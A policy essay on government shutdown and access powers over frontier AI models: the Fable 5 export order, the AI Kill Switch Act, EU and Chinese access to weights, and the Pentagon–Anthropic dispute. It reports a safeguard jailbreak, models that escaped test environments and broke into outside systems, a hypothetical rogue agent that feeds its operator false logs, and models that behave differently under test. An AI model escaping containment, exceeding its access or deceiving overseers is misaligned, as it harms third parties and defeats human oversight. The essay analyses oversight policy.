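The US government has ordered a large-scale AI shutdown once, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

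Mythos 5 and Fable 5 used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public three days before the order.

### Two accounts of a jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

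Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. Officials say they had been asking since early that morning. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

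They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

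Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government does not appear to have published evidence against it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, although Anthropic had shared the report with her. Anthropic's account looks better supported on the narrow question of what this jailbreak would have added to a hacker's abilities.

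Officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that they were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos and later told officials it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

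Others suspected that the June order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against the company unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The ruling makes the suspicion harder to dismiss but does not prove it, because those measures were separate from the June order.

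Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 it let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

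Besides the repair, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and a share of computing power for government tests. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. An official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, which another source called "a de-facto licensing regime". Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that only ten days before the June order, the president had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

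### A power that needed no new switch

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau, BIS, privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

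The larger difficulty is that using Fable may not count as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable receives only answers to their questions, never the weights or the source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

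Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a rival on the answers, which comes close to obtaining the technology. The essay counters that the rules don't treat a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House probably wouldn't have passed the bill if existing law clearly covered such access.

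No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

These doubts did not protect users while the order lasted. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening although it thought the order unjustified. A government with a weak legal case can still get a shutdown if the company cannot risk disobeying while it waits for a judge.

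The June order supports both sides of the argument about mandates. The order required only jurisdiction over the company, which bears out supporters' claim that a mandatory off-switch would add little risk of theft. For the same reason, an American shutdown order could already affect users in Seoul or Lyon before any legislator proposed a mandate, and rejecting the mandate would not change that.

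A less famous request may be more worrying. Several weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. Other reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The cutoff became public only through later press reports. People would probably notice if a government misused a shutdown power to switch off a whole model, but a government can cut off a single customer much more quietly.

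Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so both lost access to the models under the June order. This probably helped the foreign users, because Americans had their own reasons to complain. If the company had been checking nationality, Americans could have kept their access while the government left everyone else cut off with little political backlash. American officials similarly stopped resisting Britain's order to Apple once it covered only British users.

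### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. The models had escaped their test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. One was a version of GPT and another was a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

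Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The models had internet access because a vendor had wrongly given it to them, not because they had broken out, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

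These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

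The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the action would have to be proportionate. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
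- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second has a threshold of harm. AI agents often do things their operators didn't ask for, so an official who wanted a reason to act under the fourth could probably find one. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on what the official could order.

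All four definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's faults. This protects companies that look for problems, but it may also leave out the OpenAI incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. Supporters could answer that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Congress should settle this before passing the bill.

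The bill would probably not have authorised the June order to Anthropic either. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the model, and nobody has reported that it caused deaths or large losses. But the bill does not narrow export-control law, so Commerce could issue the same order again.

A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for orders.

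Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day. A company with just enough annual revenue from the system to be covered, $500 million, would owe that full amount after 25 days of defiance.

Rasser would put more of the burden on the government. He wants an independent agency that could review an urgent threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, followed by a written determination within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A mistaken order could still last longer than the June shutdown did, but it would probably be narrower, because a minor jailbreak would require only a repair and monitoring. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the natural base for such an agency, has only about 30 staff.

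Under the bill, Homeland Security would send a shutdown order and the company would carry it out. The department would have no remote control, so an attacker could not gain control of the off-switch by breaking into the department alone. This reduces the danger that the CyberScoop essay describes in a mandatory off-switch, though attackers would still have reason to target the company's controls.

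A greater concern is that later administrations would inherit the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* objects that the Trump administration would be the one deciding when to use it. CISA would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so a president could widen the bill's reach without going back to Congress.

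In November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. If the bill does not clear the House Homeland Security Committee in this Congress, he will be better placed to promote it in the next. The public may be receptive. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

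### When the company does not act

Both the June order and Lieu's bill rely on a company that is able to stop its model. Large AI systems run across many computers, and there is no single plug to pull, as Scribner points out. In October 2026 four political scientists, led by Jeff Colgan of Brown University, published a study of what American authorities could do if the company failed to act. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the crudest:

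| Step | Response | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using it |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator |
| 5 | Compel others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords |
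| 6 | Cut its electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government |

One example is a moderately dangerous AI agent. A mid-sized firm obtains a leading developer's model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to hundreds of organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

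Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully in such a case. Officials would first have to find the right building. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent incidents after they lost their grid connection. It is also unclear which officials have the authority to order a disconnection. If the firms involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

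The study leaves out civilisational emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and agents that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order. A power cut would be of little use against such agents. The study's finding therefore applies to a middle range of cases, where the hardware is identifiable and the law still constrains officials.

Lieu's bill would be little help in the study's example. It would probably cover the developer, which could not stop the agent, but not the mid-sized firm, which would probably earn too little to qualify. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and include too little detail about how anyone would carry out the decision.

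This weakens the case for a shutdown law as protection against rogue AI. The law would work best against a cooperative company running its own model, the kind of company over which the government already has the most leverage. An administration that wanted to punish such a company, or cut off its foreign customers, would face none of the practical obstacles the study describes.

### Europe's fear of an American switch

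The European Commission hopes to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, partly through a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. As Chavez describes, the proposal would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, from the lowest, which requires infrastructure in the EU, to the highest, which requires control of the whole supply chain, free from interference by countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which would sometimes mean replacing an American service with a European one.

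European officials can cite an earlier case from The Hague. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony, after reporting indicated that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely.

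Chavez doubts that European ownership would solve the problem. A European cloud may still depend on American chips, software or models. A European agency using Fable through a European-owned service in June would have lost the model along with everyone else. Only the highest level would clearly protect the agency, and Europe would need years and billions of euros to build enough services at that level.

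He would rather have the United States limit its own power. Under his rules, it could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. In ordinary cases it would give notice, name the legal authority it was using and allow time to fix the problem. A faster process would apply in narrowly defined emergencies. A full cutoff would be the last resort, and AI systems that support essential public services, such as health care, would keep running even then.

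For an order aimed at a whole model, the government would also have to justify the order's breadth and choose the narrowest form that addressed its concern. The June order would have failed that test, since it named no particular target and covered every ally. But officials might well have argued that the jailbreak was a serious security breach and an emergency, so the rules might have changed the order's scope more than its timing. Narrower orders also have a disadvantage for foreigners, who would lose the unintended protection they get when an order affects Americans too.

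The harder problem is whether allies could rely on such rules. Chavez acknowledges that Washington's powers to cut off customers are in permanent statutes, while a president can quickly revoke a promise made in an executive order. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on sharing AI safety tests. Chavez therefore proposes testing the commitments in deals under an American programme for exporting AI, and eventually having Congress make them law. A later Congress could repeal that law, but only in public, and until then a judge might enforce it.

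Many allies seem to want access to American AI more than independence from it. After the June order, leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a channel for trusted partners to regain access to the models, and EU officials later made a similar request. Such a channel would help countries that Washington already trusts, but it would give no added protection to other countries or to an ally that had just fallen out with the president.

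### Where a second government's order would work

Whether another government could use the same kind of power depends mainly on where the model runs and who controls the machines:

| Where the model runs | Order from the developer's own government | Order from a second government |
|---|---|---|
| On servers the developer controls | Can stop it worldwide | Can stop it in that country, and elsewhere only if the company gives way |
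| On a cloud company's servers, from downloaded weights | Stops it only at cloud companies that must obey | The same, for cloud companies it has power over |
| On private machines, from downloaded weights | Stops it only on machines within reach of its own authorities | The same |

If France ordered Anthropic to withdraw a hosted model, Anthropic could block connections from France and keep serving everyone else, much as it already kept its most advanced models from countries that the US government considers adversaries. A user's approximate location is far easier to check than their nationality. France could demand a worldwide shutdown, but its main threat would be to close the French market, and a company might prefer leaving France to complying. The United States can prosecute an American company and its executives at home, and they cannot avoid that by leaving a foreign market.

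A government could seize a hosted model's servers on its own territory or cut their power. Users elsewhere might then notice only a slower service if the developer had spare capacity in other countries, but they might lose the service if most of the chips were in that one country. The location of new data centres will therefore affect how many governments can interrupt a service, though the home government will keep its power over the company.

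Through legal demands, other governments can usually shut down a hosted model only within their own borders, while the home government can shut it down everywhere. Stealing the shutdown power would require taking over the company's systems, whether or not a mandate exists. Inheritance is the most open of the three routes, because every new American president takes over the power that the Commerce Department used in June.

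Customers who distrust the US government could switch to a model hosted by a Chinese company, and Rasser fears that unpredictable American shutdowns will encourage them to do so. They would then depend on the Chinese government in the same way. Running a downloaded model on their own machines protects them better, because the developer cannot take it back, even if a government orders it to.

An order can still have a limited effect on downloadable models. A government can order a developer to stop publishing new weights, websites under its control to remove old ones, and cloud companies to stop running a model. Lieu's bill does not clearly cover only companies that run their own models, so an American cloud company that earned enough from someone else's open model might have to shut it down. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical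 chokepoints, and a file that people have already copied has none.

This protects users from all three routes, because nobody holds a switch that another government could demand, steal or inherit. It also protects anyone who uses a dangerous model, unless the chips have their own off-switches.

Some private copies of closed models, like the one in Colgan and colleagues' example, fall between the two cases. The developer keeps the weights off the public internet, but a customer runs them on hardware the developer does not control. If that customer were in Germany, an American order to the developer would stop new sales and updates but not the customer's copy. German authorities could order the customer to turn it off, but the US government would have to ask them to.

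## What governments gain from compulsory access to AI models

A government can probably learn most of what it needs for safety testing without a copy of a model's weights. Having a copy mainly makes the government independent of the developer and lets it use the model for purposes other than testing. Of the EU, China and the United States, only the EU appears to have AI rules in force that expressly let a regulator demand access to weights. As of early December 2026, the EU had not announced such a demand.

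### Four depths of access

An evaluator who can only query a released model has about the same access as a paying customer. He can measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but he can't tell whether it could have carried out the ones it refused. He also has to trust the developer about which model is answering. In April 2025, Meta came second on a public chatbot leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and that it had not released.

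Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Testing it before release also gives the developer time to fix what the evaluators find. But anyone who steals an evaluator's login can use the model without safeguards, at least until the developer notices and cuts off the account.

Evaluators working on the developer's premises can also study the calculations inside the model, retrain a copy to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and question the staff. This helps because some models behave differently when they detect a test. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that access to a model's internals allows stronger tests and better explanations of failures than queries do, and that developers could provide it with little added security risk.

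An official who holds the weights can do all this without the developer's help or knowledge. So can a thief who copies them.

| Access | What it adds for an honest evaluator | What a dishonest or hacked government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | How the public version behaves | Little more than any customer |
| Testing an unreleased or unguarded version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Use it for cyberattacks until the developer cuts off access |
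| Inspecting internals on the developer's premises | Hidden abilities and causes of failures | Pass trade secrets to a rival, or exploit flaws in the safeguards |
| Holding the weights | Tests that the developer cannot watch or interrupt | Run, retrain and copy the model indefinitely |

The last step is the only irreversible one, because the developer could not recall a copy of the weights. Copying a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two and a quarter hours.

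### What Brussels may demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and any request for access must state its purpose and legal basis. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act applies whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

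The detailed regulation came into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). It lets the European Commission ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to "inspect and modify" the state of the system during a test. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means studying them on the developer's machines or receiving a copy. A developer could argue that the evaluation doesn't need a copy, but nothing in the regulation rules one out.

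Two trade associations had opposed the draft in April. BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted every reference to outsiders' access to weights removed. It argued that monitored queries, joint testing or secure computers kept in the developer's custody would be enough for regulators. CCIA Europe (2026) said that regulators should preferably use queries and turn to model access only as a last resort. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the broad powers because they help the EU scrutinise models and hold developers to account.

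The Commission kept the weights on its list but made concessions on smaller points. The draft would have let it make developers "disable and remove" logs of its access. The final version lets it make them disable the logs, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Developers can now raise concerns about an outside expert's independence or competence, and they have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14.

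So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes them as requests for information. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

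### China's filings and America's agreements

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and to give "necessary" technical and data support. The measures do not mention model weights, but an official could probably interpret the duty to give support as covering them.

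China's assessment of AI models largely tests the public version's answers. Under a 2024 technical document, developers were to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern political content that China forbids. A regulator hardly needs the model's weights to check these answers.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives officials a way to request access to a developer's models. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can obtain them too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, downloaded DeepSeek's models and tested them in 2025.

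American developers give CAISI access by agreement. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American laboratories now take part. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*).

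CAISI cannot order anyone to hand over weights under a voluntary agreement, but Chavez thinks the June export order showed that companies probably have little freedom to refuse.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would go further than the EU. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to a summary from Congress Docket, developers would have to provide materials on request, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

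More recent drafts have focused on audits and blocking powers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a House bill from June that would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a federal power to block unsafe models. Auditors and officials with a blocking power would need some access to the models, but not necessarily to the weights.

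| | Status in late 2026 | Can officials demand weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2026 regulation | In force | Access, yes; a copy, unclear |
| China's 2023 interim measures | In force | Not expressly |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | Yes, on request |

### Must every regulator get the same access?

None of these rules requires a developer to give one government the same access it has given another. The benchmark in the EU regulation is the access that the developer's own employees have, not the access that CAISI gets.

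In practice the access is unequal. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that an EU spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models. The agency wanted to test a hacking tool and negotiated for access, and the EU did not publicly invoke Article 92 to get it.

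Developers have also been slow to keep voluntary promises. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet given Britain's testing institute this access. No developer is publicly known to have left a market to avoid a regulator's inspection, or given a regulator a deliberately weakened model. But the main compulsory power in Europe is only four months old, and a regulator that can only send queries to a model might not notice that it is a weakened version.

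The surest way for an AI company to avoid compulsory access to its models is to stay out of the markets that require it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese regulators cannot use a filing process to request anything from them, but the European market is harder to give up.

BSA made the argument about the least trustworthy jurisdiction almost word for word, warning that compelling access to weights "sets a precedent for similar demands" from countries with weaker security or rule of law, or with hostile interests. BSA's members would dislike the European rule even if no other country copied it, but its warning about precedent is reasonable. A foreign government could quote the European list in its own law, and the EU would then find it awkward to object.

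The argument about reuse is weaker for AI models than it was for encryption. Apple could tell the FBI that it had no software to unlock an iPhone. An AI developer always has its own weights, so it could never give a similar answer, with or without a European mandate. But the mandate could create a second copy of the weights outside the developer's control, and a tested procedure for delivering one.

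An American developer might also face contradictory orders. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for American export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule. The Commerce Department could still impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did in June with an order that would have barred all foreigners, including European evaluators. The developer would then have to choose between a European fine and American prosecution. An American veto would protect the weights from EU authorities but would do little to reassure Europeans.

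### When the regulator is the target

Hackers have already stolen companies' secrets from regulators. In 2016 they broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make about $4 million. In late 2020 intruders at the European Medicines Agency accessed confidential documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine. Some later appeared online, altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Model weights would be more valuable to a thief than either, because the thief could use them immediately.

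BSA cites a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, that catalogued 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. Companies are already exposed to these attacks, so a regulator's copy should be judged by how much risk it adds. At the invented 1% yearly chance of failure used earlier, a developer alone would have about a 10% chance of losing the weights within ten years. If five regulators also held copies, the chance that at least one of the six lost them in that time would be about 45%.

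Very little is public about how testing bodies protect what they hold. The AI Act requires the authorities to have adequate cybersecurity, and the 2026 regulation extends that duty to outside experts. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment, and may dismiss the expert if those arrangements lapse. CCIA Europe had asked for a strict, verified security requirement and for experts to delete what they had received when their contracts ended. The final text includes no explicit deletion rule and no specific standard for protecting model weights. Whether and how CAISI stores unguarded models does not seem to be public.

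The EU's procedure can also leak secrets in a less obvious way. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, and the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets. A limited number of named outside lawyers and experts working for the accused company can normally see the file unredacted. They must promise not to share it, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. These rules are sensible for contracts and emails, but model weights should probably never go into such a file.

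The simplest way to avoid all this is to bring the evaluators to the model. On November 27 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The Commission asked how long the evaluators should stay, who should grade them and what they should be free to publish. It also raised the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably so that they don't get too close to the company.

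On-site inspection creates no extra copies of the model. But the developer owns the building and the computers, so it could watch the tests or prepare for them. A developer that saw the questions could train the next version to pass, which is why the Commission wants to be able to turn off logging.

The trade associations still have a good objection to switching off logging. Companies use logs to detect misuse of their systems, so a spy with an evaluator's credentials would also want them off. BSA suggests a logging method that both sides agree on in advance, and CCIA Europe suggests controlled testing environments that keep the logs. The final wording allows either, since it stops logging only as far as the evaluation needs. If the two sides can agree on one, the case for giving a regulator its own copy of the model becomes quite weak. The main remaining reason would be that a developer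 might obstruct inspectors, but such a developer could also obstruct delivery of the copy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

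When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. As Amodei pointed out, the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

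Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco soon blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it reviewed the matter. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless". Rozenshtein had already described the attempt as "legally dubious". These rulings concern how the government punished Anthropic and do not oblige the Pentagon to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

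This is an imperfect test of the inheritance route, because the same administration signed the contract and then wanted different terms. But that arguably makes the warning stronger. Legislators who worry about the next president should also allow for the current one changing his mind within a few months.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, which was a customer, because the government still needed the company's consent. An agency that already held the weights for safety testing could retrain the model to remove its refusals without the developer's cooperation, and the developer might never find out. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy, which also runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, demand weights. A strict legal limit restricting the weights to testing would help, but outsiders would struggle to detect breaches.

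The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic answered that it could not do so once the model was running on the military's systems. If that is right, the company could no longer stop misuse there directly and was relying on the contract and on whatever Claude had been trained to refuse.

### Access to users' conversations

An evaluator who questions a model learns nothing about what other people have asked it. Police who want a suspect's conversations get stored records from the provider under different laws. In the United States, they normally need a judge's warrant for the contents, and under the CLOUD Act the provider's duty to disclose data also covers data it holds abroad.

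Chavez describes two further powers. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can compel a provider to help secretly with surveillance of foreigners overseas. The authority lapsed in June 2026, but collection under existing approvals continues into 2027. The government can also tap foreign networks without a provider's help. Companies publish counts of the demands they receive, but the law lets them report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. Microsoft's latest report, which covers the second half of 2025, includes a case in which it handed over a European business customer's content.

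Access to users' conversations most resembles the encryption dispute, because the government wants to read private people's words and needs a company to get them. A record of whose conversations the government wanted would itself be worth stealing, as Google's list of surveillance targets was. A court can also make a provider keep conversations it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had erased, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

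Encryption protects conversations with an AI less than it protects messages between people, because the model has to read the conversation. Deleting conversations promptly helps, as does confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even from the machine's operator while processing it. Chavez thinks confidential computing is narrowing this gap in protection for running models, though less so for training them. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. A government that banned such protections, or ordered providers to keep every conversation, would be repeating the demand Britain made of Apple, but for AI. An order to store conversations locally would be closer to what China obtained with iCloud.

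Chavez proposes that American investigators approach a foreign government body or hospital directly, with notice and a chance to object, before going to its provider. Justice Department guidance from 2017 already set out a similar practice for business customers. Foreign supervision also has a precedent. After a newspaper revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was taking European payment records from the banking network SWIFT, allied governments won European oversight of each request. Neither arrangement would do much for ordinary users, who have no government department to negotiate for them.

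The two kinds of access can overlap. Employees who maintain an AI service can sometimes see users' conversations, and the EU regulation allows access to hosting computers and to everything that employees can reach. The Commission would usually find it hard to justify a request for users' messages, because its purpose is to evaluate models. But an evaluator with the same access as an engineer may see them anyway. If logging were turned off, neither the company nor its users could easily find out what the evaluator had read.
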